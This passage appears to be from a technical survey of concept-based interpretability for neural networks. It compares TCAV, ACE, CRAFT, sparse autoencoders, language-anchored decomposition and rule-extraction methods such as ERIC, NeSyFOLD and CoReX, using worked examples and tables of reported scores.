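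TCAV can also help explain a network's mistakes. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight.

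The choice of classifier seems to matter little. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the usual support vector machine with a faster calculation and reports similar explanations for GoogLeNet.

### Finding concepts that nobody has listed

TCAV can only test the concepts that a user thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, presented a method called ACE that produces candidates from the pictures themselves. For one class, such as police vans, it has four steps:

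1. Divide each picture into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize every segment to a full picture, run it through the network and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Group segments with similar activations into clusters, and discard those that lie far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Treat each cluster as a set of examples of one concept and calculate its TCAV score.

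Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For police vans, the lettering on the van was important, but the asphalt under it was not. For basketball, the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers then inspected 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. Someone listing concepts to test for basketball might well have left out jerseys.

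The clusters are clearly coherent. About 30 people tried to pick the segment that didn't belong from sets of six, and they were right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts. But the clusters have no names. When the participants described each one in a word, on average only 56 per cent chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". They probably all saw the same thing in the segments, but the two names would lead to different predictions about a picture of someone from behind.

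ACE also assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, although a patch of a picture can contain several concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, criticise this, along with the artificial filling around each segment and the information lost with the discarded segments. Their alternative starts with rectangular crops from all the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong. It then breaks down the activations of those crops by non-negative matrix factorisation:

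A ≈ UWᵀ

- A holds the activations, with one row for each of n crops and one column for each of p neurons.
- W holds the concept directions. It has p rows and r columns, and each column lists how much every neuron contributes to one concept.
- U holds the amounts. It has n rows and r columns, and each row lists how much of every concept is present in one crop.

The user chooses r, which is much smaller than n or p. An algorithm then looks for the U and W, with no negative entries, that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and UWᵀ.

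In a small invented case with three neurons and two concepts, the directions might be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A crop with amounts 2 and 1 then has the activations

2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3)

The third neuron contributes to both concepts, so a name for that neuron alone would mix them. Because no entry is negative, concepts can't cancel each other out. This makes the parts easier to interpret and tends to set many entries to zero.

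The CRAFT method can split concepts that still look mixed. A classifier's last layers gradually merge everything that belongs to the same class, so a late layer may blend several concepts into one. Fel and colleagues take the 10 per cent of crops in which an unclear concept is strongest and factorise their activations again in an earlier layer. They then asked people whether a crop fitted better with the resulting sub-concept or with the original concept. Machine learning experts chose the sub-concept 76 per cent of the time, and other participants 75 per cent.

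CRAFT also measures importance differently from TCAV, because gradients in large networks are noisy. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and passes them through the rest of the network. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a quantity from the statistics of sensitivity analysis:

Sᵢ = E[V(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / V(Y)

Y is the output, V is its variance and M₋ᵢ are the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the average variance that remains when those multipliers are fixed and only concept i changes. An index near zero means the concept makes almost no difference to the output. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of this index, the class score fell faster than when they used TCAV's order.

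In one of their examples, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when shovelling snow. The factorisation supplied only directions and typical crops, and the researchers named the concepts by looking at the crops.

CRAFT's explanations sometimes make people much better at predicting a network's answers. In a task about huskies and wolves, participants predicting the answers of a biased network were right 95.5 per cent of the time with CRAFT by the last session, compared with 72.7 per cent with ACE and 62.9 per cent with no explanation. The benefit was much smaller in a task about leaves. In a task about red foxes and kit foxes, participants did worse with CRAFT or ACE than with no explanation.

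### Sparse autoencoders for language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a vector of activations for every token. These vectors represent many things, from grammar to legal vocabulary. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with only a few features active at a time. If so, most features can't have a dedicated neuron.

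A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. Its two parts are an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector z. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most entries of z can be zero, and each entry shows how strongly one feature is present. The decoder uses z to build x̂, an approximation of the original vector. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the two b terms are offsets. Training minimises

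L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is large when x̂ differs greatly from x. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose that x is (1.2, 1.6) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Amounts of 1.2 and 1.6 of the first two directions reproduce x exactly, with a penalty of 2.8λ. An amount of 2 of the third also reproduces x exactly, but with a penalty of 2λ, so training favours the single feature. The penalty is usually meant to have this effect. But if the network had stored two separate concepts in this vector, the autoencoder would still merge them into one feature.

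Real autoencoders are far larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) studied a layer that produces 2,304 numbers per token in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model. The autoencoders expand these numbers into 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 are active at once. Many recent designs directly limit the number of active features instead of using the penalty. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest.

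Tens of thousands of features are too many to name by hand, so researchers have language models name them. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model received only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The naming score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses essentially the same score, computed on texts not used to write the description.

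This tests label accuracy, and early results were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that the learned features consistently outscored the baselines, especially in early layers. The advantage remained when descriptions were scored only on randomly chosen text, which lowers the scores by leaving out the strongest and clearest examples. Researchers have since trained autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

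### Comparisons with random models and random features

If the naming score detects what a network has learned, it should be low for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model name 100 features from each autoencoder.

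In the smallest models, the random versions had relatively low naming scores, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores of the two versions overlapped across the layers. The method did fail on a control version in which each token received new random numbers every time it appeared, with scores that stayed close to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a feature can respond to that word without any training. In an untrained model, for example, one feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". Descriptions of such features are easy to write and may well be accurate, but they reveal nothing the network has learned.

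Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activate a feature. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. They conclude that the average naming score is a poor measure of what a network has learned, but explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

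Korznikov and colleagues left the language model as it was and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version they froze the decoder, and with it the feature directions, at random values. In another they froze the encoder, so that chance largely determined which texts activate a feature. In a third version, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

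They compared the versions on several tests. One measures explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Another, the editing test, puts features from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

| Version of the autoencoder | Explained variance (JumpReLU design) | Editing score (BatchTopK design) |
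|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version reached a naming score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7.

The closest matches therefore come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is the least random of the three. Its decoder can still learn a lot, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Even a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. The completely frozen versions usually do worse, by a wide margin in the table, which is good evidence that training contributes something. But directions drawn at random still get an editing score of about 0.6, which is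 much too high for a good score to prove that the features are real.

The same paper contains a more damaging experiment, in which the correct directions were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, two values that nobody knows for a real network. When all features were equally frequent, three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

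When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other designs between 7 and 9 per cent, and almost all of these were the most frequent features. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well while using the wrong directions. TopK's success shows that this isn't inevitable, but it depended on conditions that real text doesn't meet.

Autoencoder features can also be compared with linear probes, the classifiers that produce concept activation vectors. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of a concept and can use the whole layer. If an autoencoder has isolated the concept, one of its features should be enough to detect it. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single most relevant feature for concepts such as sentiment, profession and programming language, and trained a probe on that feature only. At one sparsity setting the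 accuracy was 0.70, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but the autoencoder with the frozen decoder also scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

They also cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who used probing as a case study to test whether sparse autoencoders are useful, as evidence that the features generalise poorly across tasks. An ordinary probe is a more direct way to find a concept that a user can name and label, so the case for autoencoders depends on finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

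Defenders of sparse autoencoders can cite earlier comparisons of trained and random models that had a different outcome. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that naming scores clearly distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may differ from chess because words are already sparse and aligned with meanings before any network processes them.

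They also suggest that a random network may perform a simple computation, passing on the structure of its input, and that the autoencoder may describe this correctly. This is a fair defence of the autoencoder, but it means that a high naming score can't show that a feature came from training. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders. They propose requiring new designs to beat the frozen versions by a clear margin.

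### Joining discovery and naming

ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders find the directions before anyone names them. In a July 2026 preprint, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues reverse this order with a method they call language-anchored decomposition.

For each class, a language model generates 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for cats. The method excludes the class name itself. CLIP, the model trained on pictures and text, then estimates where each phrase applies. The researchers draw a small red circle at one position in the picture and have CLIP compare the marked picture with the phrase. They repeat this across a grid, typically seven by seven. The results form a matrix S, with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each phrase.

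The factorisation has the same form as in CRAFT, except that the amounts are already fixed:

A ≈ SWᵀ

Here A contains the classifier's activations at each position. The algorithm learns only W, so each column of W is the direction that best accounts for the activations where its phrase applies, given all the other phrases. The classifier doesn't change. To explain a new picture, the method keeps W and calculates new amounts from the classifier's activations.

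Akash and colleagues compared the method with CRAFT and two other factorisation methods, ICE and FACE, on 500 ImageNet classes. FACE adds a penalty that keeps the classifier's predictions the same after reconstruction. The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added, and the deletion score measures how much it deteriorates as they are removed. Higher scores are better on both measures.

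| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Language-anchored decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| The same without the fixed phrases | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

Without the fixed phrases, the deletion score of language-anchored decomposition drops from 0.902 to 0.507, which the researchers take as evidence that language leads the algorithm to better directions. The drop exaggerates the benefit of language, because CRAFT scores 0.808 without it. FACE, which also doesn't use language, does better on deletion than language-anchored decomposition. On photographs of the retina, however, language-anchored decomposition scores 0.954 on deletion and FACE scores 0.863. The researchers attribute this to eye diseases showing up in small, well-defined areas.

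None of these scores measures whether the names are right. A column of W is first linked to the phrase "maple neck" through CLIP's estimates, which may be wrong. For a new picture, the amounts are computed from the classifier's activations, without using CLIP. Akash and colleagues show that the concept scores change considerably after fitting, and argue that the classifier, rather than CLIP, therefore determines which concepts remain. But the further the concept scores move from CLIP's estimates, the weaker the connection between the column and its phrase.

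The fixed list of phrases may also omit a concept that the classifier uses. If the classifier recognises basketball by the lines on the court and no phrase describes them, the fit will tend to assign that evidence to phrases that apply in the same places. A reader would then see "player dribbling" when the network had responded to the lines.

### Wrong directions and wrong names

A method can find a direction that doesn't correspond to anything in the network, or it can find a real one and give it the wrong name. Tests for one error often miss the other. For instance, the naming score of a sparse autoencoder measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active. Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at its random initial values, and GPT-4o-mini could still describe some of the features well. Those descriptions were accurate even though chance largely determined the features.

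The "dotted" directions for zebras were wrong in this sense, and renaming them would not have helped. Repeating the test revealed the problem, because their scores were inconsistent when the classifier was trained on different random pictures. Sparse autoencoders also have trouble with this check. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Even when a direction passes the check, that is not evidence that the network uses it causally.

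A direction can have the wrong name even if it appears every time training is repeated. Kim and colleagues trained a direction on pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three best matches were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives in photographs tend to wear suits. Training on more pictures of the same kind would produce the same direction. To choose between the names "CEO" and "suit", a researcher needs pictures that show one without the other, such as executives in T-shirts and waiters in suits.

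## How are rules and relations read out of a trained network?

Researchers look for rules that connect a network's concepts to its answer, because even a list of accurately named concepts doesn't show how the network combines them. A face with its parts mixed up still has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so a network that rejects it must be sensitive to more than the presence of those parts. Researchers began extracting such rules in the 1990s, from small networks whose inputs usually had names already.

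### Reading the weights or fitting the outputs

A neuron adds up weighted inputs, which makes it awkward to describe with rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Suppose a neuron has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 and an offset of −3, and that it is active when the total is above zero. A single input brings the total to −0.9 at most, while any two bring it to at least 0.9, so the neuron is active when at least two inputs are on. Describing this with if-then rules takes one rule for each pair of inputs. Describing a neuron that needs at least five of ten inputs takes 252 rules.

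Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N conditions are true. Their algorithm groups a neuron's incoming weights by size and replaces each weight with the average of its group. It removes the groups that can't affect whether the neuron is active, retrains the offsets to compensate, and writes out the rule. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from hand-written rules about DNA, so many neurons had a meaning before training began.

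*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that extracts a decision tree from a network without examining its weights. TREPAN generates inputs, records the network's outputs and grows a tree that predicts them. Each branch tests an M-of-N condition, and the program extends the tree where the estimated gain in fidelity to the network is largest. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples to learn from at each successive branch, but TREPAN can generate more and label them with the network's outputs.

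*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) takes its terms for rule extraction methods from a 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues. Decompositional methods, such as Towell and Shavlik's, extract rules for separate parts of a network. Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, treat the network as a black box and relate its outputs to its inputs. They are an early form of what DARPA later called model induction.

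A decompositional rule approximates the arithmetic that the network performs. A pedagogical rule depends only on the network's answers, so any mechanism that gave the same answers would lead to the same rule. Neither approach works well on photographs, because an image network has millions of weights and a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Most recent methods therefore combine the two by taking facts about concepts from the inner layers and then fitting a rule that predicts the network's answers from those facts.

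### From detected parts to a logical clause

Many explanations of image classifiers highlight the regions that mattered, but highlighting can't show how those regions are related. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives the example of windows, which are above one another in a tower and side by side in a bungalow. Highlighting also can't show that something is absent, or that every hole in a wheel rim is smaller than half a millimetre.

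They tested their alternative on collages of faces, which they call the Picasso dataset. In half of the pictures the eyes, nose and mouth are in the right places, and in the other half they are mixed up. Rabold and colleagues fine-tuned three networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50) on 18,002 of these pictures. Each network then classified more than 99 per cent of 1,998 test pictures correctly. To extract a rule from a network, the researchers took five steps:

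1. Train a detector for each part. The detector is a linear classifier, like the one behind a concept activation vector, but it runs at every position in a layer and marks where it finds the part. Each detector needed 500 pictures in which the part was outlined.
2. Reduce each marked area to a position. The method keeps the largest patch, or the two largest for eyes, and takes its midpoint.
3. Compare the positions. One part counts as above another if it is higher and the sideways distance is no more than twice the vertical distance.
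4. Write the parts and relations down as facts.
5. Run Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming, to learn a rule from the facts and the network's answers.

The detectors were imprecise, with an IoU as low as 0.23, but the later steps need only a rough midpoint. Suppose they find an eye at (80, 85), a nose at (112, 120) and a mouth at (110, 160), counting pixels from the left and from the top. The nose is 40 pixels higher than the mouth and 2 to the side, so it is above the mouth. The eye is 35 pixels higher than the nose and 32 to the side, so it is both above the nose and to the left of it. Without the second eye, the facts for this picture are:

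```
contains(f1, p1).  isa(p1, eye).
contains(f1, p2).  isa(p2, nose).
contains(f1, p3).  isa(p3, mouth).
top_of(p1, p2).  top_of(p1, p3).  top_of(p2, p3).
left_of(p1, p2).
```

Inductive logic programming, like the concept induction that Dalal and colleagues used to name neurons, looks for a description that fits the positive examples and none of the negative ones. But here the network's answer determines whether a picture is positive. Aleph picks one positive picture and writes the longest rule that is true of it, then drops conditions to find a shorter rule that covers many positive pictures and few negative ones. It sets aside the pictures this rule covers and starts again with another. Rabold and colleagues gave Aleph only 100 pictures, the 50 on each side closest to the network's decision boundary.

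For VGG16, Aleph learned a single rule, or clause:

```
face(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
           contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), top_of(A, B),
           contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". A picture F is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some part C above the nose. C must be an eye, because no other part is left.

On all 1,998 test pictures, the clauses' fidelity was 99.60 per cent for VGG16, 99.05 for AlexNet and 99.75 for ResNeXt, so they disagreed with the networks on about 8, 19 and 5 pictures respectively.

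These figures are less impressive than they look. Each network was wrong on fewer than 20 test pictures, so a perfect definition of a correct face, written by someone who had never examined the network, would also agree with it more than 99 per cent of the time. The VGG16 clause is close to such a definition. If the parts of a face can only trade places, there are twelve possible arrangements, and the clause accepts only the correct one because it requires the nose to have something above it and the mouth below it. Aleph learned the same clause for ResNeXt, which has a very different architecture, as one would expect if the clause described the task rather than the network.

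Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the networks use anything besides eyes, nose and mouth. They pasted these parts into both kinds of picture so that the networks couldn't tell the two kinds apart by cut edges. But a network could still respond to two dark patches in the upper half of the picture, and Aleph's rules would describe them as eyes because Aleph was given no other term for them.

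### Adding relations without choosing the concepts first

A later system from the same university, Bamberg, doesn't need a list of concepts or outlined examples. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, call it CoReX. It starts from the network's score for a class and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons that produced it. If neuron i in one layer has activation aᵢ and its weight to neuron j in the next layer is wᵢⱼ, its share, called its relevance, is

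Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

A neuron passes its relevance back to earlier neurons in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two earlier neurons, the first gets a relevance of 7.5 and the second gets 2.5. Papers on convolutional networks often call their neurons filters. CoReX passes relevance back through one filter at a time to find where in the picture that filter counted for or against the class.

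CoReX treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as one concept and keeps those with high relevance. It outlines the relevant regions and records how they overlap, how far apart they are and their relative direction. Aleph then learns rules from these facts. A person names a filter by looking at the pictures in which it contributed most.

One clause separates teapots from vases:

```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
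```

Picture A shows a teapot if a spout lies to the right of a handle and both count in favour of "teapot". A plain list would contain only "spout" and "handle". The relation makes the description more exact, but not necessarily more useful. As Finzel and colleagues note, this rule holds only for teapots that face right, and the direction a teapot faces doesn't affect whether it is a teapot. But only a relation can separate the two classes of Picasso faces, because both contain the same parts.

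Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on the Picasso faces, teapots and vases, photographs of women and men, and samples of healthy and cancerous colon tissue. Fidelity was between 0.986 and 1. In one respect this is better evidence than the earlier result, because the rules also reproduced nearly all the mistakes of the network that classified women and men. The network was wrong on 57 of 400 test photographs, and the rules disagreed with it on only one. An accurate definition of the classes would not have reproduced those mistakes.

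However, Finzel and colleagues learned those rules from the same 400 photographs and the network's answers to them, so the rules may fit quirks of individual photographs. The facts also contain some information about the network's answer, because relevance is a division of the class score and its sign and size partly depend on that answer. A fairer test would apply the rules to photographs that Aleph had not learned from, as Rabold and colleagues did with most of theirs.

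### Logic programs built from filters

ERIC, the system that Townsend and colleagues developed at Fujitsu, reduces each filter to a symbol that is either on or off. For every picture, it adds up the absolute values in the filter's activation map, and the filter is on if the total exceeds the filter's average over the training pictures. A decision-tree algorithm then learns to predict the network's answer from these on/off values, and every path through the tree becomes a rule. Finally, the researchers name a filter by looking at the ten pictures that activate it most strongly and choosing a word.

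Townsend and colleagues selected five kinds of road scene and trained a VGG16 network on each of the ten possible sets of three. Their best program, for desert roads, forest roads and streets, has 25 rules and uses 33 of the layer's 512 filters. It classified 89.4 per cent of the validation pictures correctly, compared with 94.8 per cent for the network. Across the ten sets, the drop in accuracy averaged about 10 percentage points and ranged from 0.1 to 20.8. When the researchers also replaced earlier layers with rules, accuracy fell further and the program grew exponentially.

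The first rule in the best program is

LW ∧ ¬SG → street

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". After the researchers had named filter LW "crowd" and filter SG "grass", the rule became "if there are people and no grass, the picture shows a street". Nobody would accept this as a general truth about streets, but it works when the only alternatives are desert and forest roads. It also matches one of the network's mistakes. Both the network and the program classified a forest scene with people and no grass as a street. Townsend and colleagues show three shared mistakes of this kind, but don't report how many of the network's mistakes the program reproduces overall.

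A rival system comes from the University of Texas at Dallas. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, also switch filters on or off, but use an algorithm whose rules can have exceptions. Their introductory example is

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

The algorithm finds a rule that covers many positive examples, then learns exceptions for the negative examples that the rule wrongly includes. This usually takes fewer conditions than a decision tree. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a typical result in plain English, a rule that classifies a picture as a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink.

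NeSyFOLD names the filters automatically, using a collection of pictures in which people have outlined the objects. For each filter, it takes the ten pictures that activate the filter most strongly and calculates what share of the active area each object occupies. It names the filter after the object with the largest share and any others that come close. Padalkar and colleagues call this share an IoU (intersection over union), but they divide by the active area alone, not the union. An object's share therefore doesn't shrink if the object extends far beyond the active area, so large objects such as beds and cabinets have an advantage over small ones.

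NeSyFOLD can also use its rules to make the decisions, in place of all the layers after the last convolutional one. The rules then describe the decision correctly because they produce it, although the filter names may still be wrong. This lowers accuracy, and the loss grows with the number of classes. The table compares fidelity for ERIC, NeSyFOLD, and NeSyFOLD on networks retrained so that only a few filters respond to each class.

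| Pictures | Accuracy of the original network | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 3 kinds of room | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 5 kinds of room | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10 kinds of room | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

With ten kinds of room, the ordinary NeSyFOLD rules give a different answer from the network more than half the time. Padalkar and colleagues report an average fidelity of 0.78 for NeSyFOLD and 0.70 for ERIC, but the NeSyFOLD average includes two sets of road scenes for which ERIC has no fidelity figure. On the five sets in the table, NeSyFOLD averages 0.73 and ERIC 0.70. The difference in length is more convincing because it covers all seven sets. NeSyFOLD's rules contain 120 conditions on average, compared with 211 for ERIC.

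Retraining shortens the rules to an average of 36 conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports reductions of more than 60 per cent without any loss of accuracy or fidelity. This is correct when the shorter rules are compared with the longer ones, but both are less accurate than the original networks. Average accuracy over the seven sets is 0.90 for the networks, 0.75 for the longer rules and 0.78 for the shorter ones.

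Most of the lost accuracy comes from turning each filter into an on-off value, which discards how far the filter is above its threshold, information the original network can use. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such rule sets are often less accurate than the networks they replace, and try to reduce the loss by training class-specific filters.

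Researchers have since applied the same approach to sparse features instead of filters. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and has none of the filters that ERIC assumes stand for objects. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore add a layer that works much like a sparse autoencoder. They turn its few active features into on-off values, learn rules with the algorithm from NeSyFOLD, and use the rules to make the decision. A rule is only as meaningful as the features in it, so doubts about whether such features correspond to anything in the network also apply to the rules.

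### Graphs of parts

ERIC and NeSyFOLD learn rules about filters, but many filters respond to several things. In 2018, Quanshi Zhang, Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), introduced explanatory graphs, which represent these responses as separate nodes. For example, one filter can have a node for an animal's head and another for its leg. Each level of the graph corresponds to a layer of the network. An edge connects two nodes that tend to be active together in a consistent spatial arrangement.

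The group also used And-Or graphs. An And node lists parts that must all be present, and an Or node lists alternatives. For instance, a bicycle could be an And node with a frame, two wheels and handlebars. The handlebars could be an Or node with a straight and a curved version. In the DARPA program, the UCLA team combined such graphs with deep networks and formal logic.

Graphs show how parts are arranged, which ERIC's rules leave out, and don't assume that each filter has a single meaning. But Townsend and colleagues point out that the nodes of these graphs represent only what is present, so the graphs can't express a condition like "no grass". An explanatory graph also doesn't give a rule for the network's final answer. To get such a rule, Zhang and colleagues later trained networks to make each filter respond to only one part, and built a decision tree from the parts.

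### AND-OR interactions

Zhang, now at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has since led work on a different kind of logical description, which needs neither named concepts nor access to the layers. The researcher divides an input into a few variables, such as words or regions of a picture, and masks them in every possible combination. Let v(T) be the network's output when only the variables in the set T are visible. The AND interaction of a set S is

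I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

The Harsanyi dividend of a set S of input variables is the part of the network's output that appears only when all the variables in S are visible together. Game theorists use the same formula to calculate what a coalition adds beyond what the smaller groups within it contribute.

Suppose the variables are the wheels and the handlebars in a picture of a bicycle. The bicycle score is 0 when both are masked, 1 when only the wheels are visible, 1 when only the handlebars are visible, and 5 when both are. The interactions are:

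- I(wheels) = 1 − 0 = 1
- I(handlebars) = 1 − 0 = 1
- I(wheels, handlebars) = 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3

The interactions add up to 5, the score for the whole picture. For a masked version, adding only the interactions among its visible parts gives the right score too. The sums always match exactly because the formula only rearranges the outputs. With ten variables, there are 1,024 masked versions and 1,024 interactions (counting the output when everything is masked), and the sums would match just as exactly if the outputs were random numbers.

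The claim that only a few interactions are large could be false. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that it holds for networks trained on tables, text and images. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that it follows from three conditions. The network must have no interactions among very large numbers of variables, its confidence must rise on average as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence must not collapse when much of the input is masked. These conditions are plausible for many classifiers, but the first excludes some of the functions that would need a great many interactions. Experiments are needed to check whether a given network meets them.

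The number of interactions a network appears to have also depends on which operators are available. An OR interaction contributes when at least one of its variables is visible. An OR interaction of 1 and an AND interaction of 4 also describe the bicycle scores above exactly, since one visible part gives 1 and both give 1 + 4 = 5. Zhang's group chooses between such descriptions by minimising the total size of the interactions, but here both totals are 5. Only the earlier description includes a separate contribution from the wheels, even though both give the same outputs.

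The M-of-N neuron is a harder case. A neuron that outputs 1 when at least two of three inputs are on, and 0 otherwise, has an AND interaction of 1 for every pair and −2 for all three. If the threshold is five of ten inputs, the neuron has 638 non-zero AND interactions, although Towell and Shavlik could describe it with one rule. The network has no separate component for any of the 638. They describe the neuron's outputs correctly, but AND interactions are an awkward way to express an M-of-N rule.

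Masking causes a further problem because the network has to receive something in place of a hidden word or image region, such as a blank token or a grey patch, and its response to the replacement becomes part of the interactions. A different replacement can therefore produce different interactions for the same picture and network.

### Why a matching rule may not be the network's rule

Working with photographs of women and men, Finzel and colleagues found that different rules could match the same network almost equally well. One learned rule relied on an artefact at the border of a picture. When they excluded that concept and left the network unchanged, Aleph learned other rules that covered all the same examples except the one photograph with the artefact.

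A more direct check is to switch off the filters that appear in the rules and see whether the network performs worse. Finzel and colleagues first switched off the filters with low relevance, then also switched off those in the rules. They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the network's positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.

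| Pictures | Fidelity of the rules | F1 without the low-relevance filters | F1 without the rule filters as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso faces, training | 0.986 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Picasso faces, test | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women and men, test | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots and vases, training | 0.997 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colon tissue, test | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Fidelity is almost the same in every row, but the effect of removing the filters ranges from a collapse in performance to no change. The network still separated teapots from vases perfectly without any of the ten filters in the teapot rules. The explanation "It is a teapot because the spout is to the right of the handle" therefore predicts this network's answers without identifying anything the network needs to produce them.

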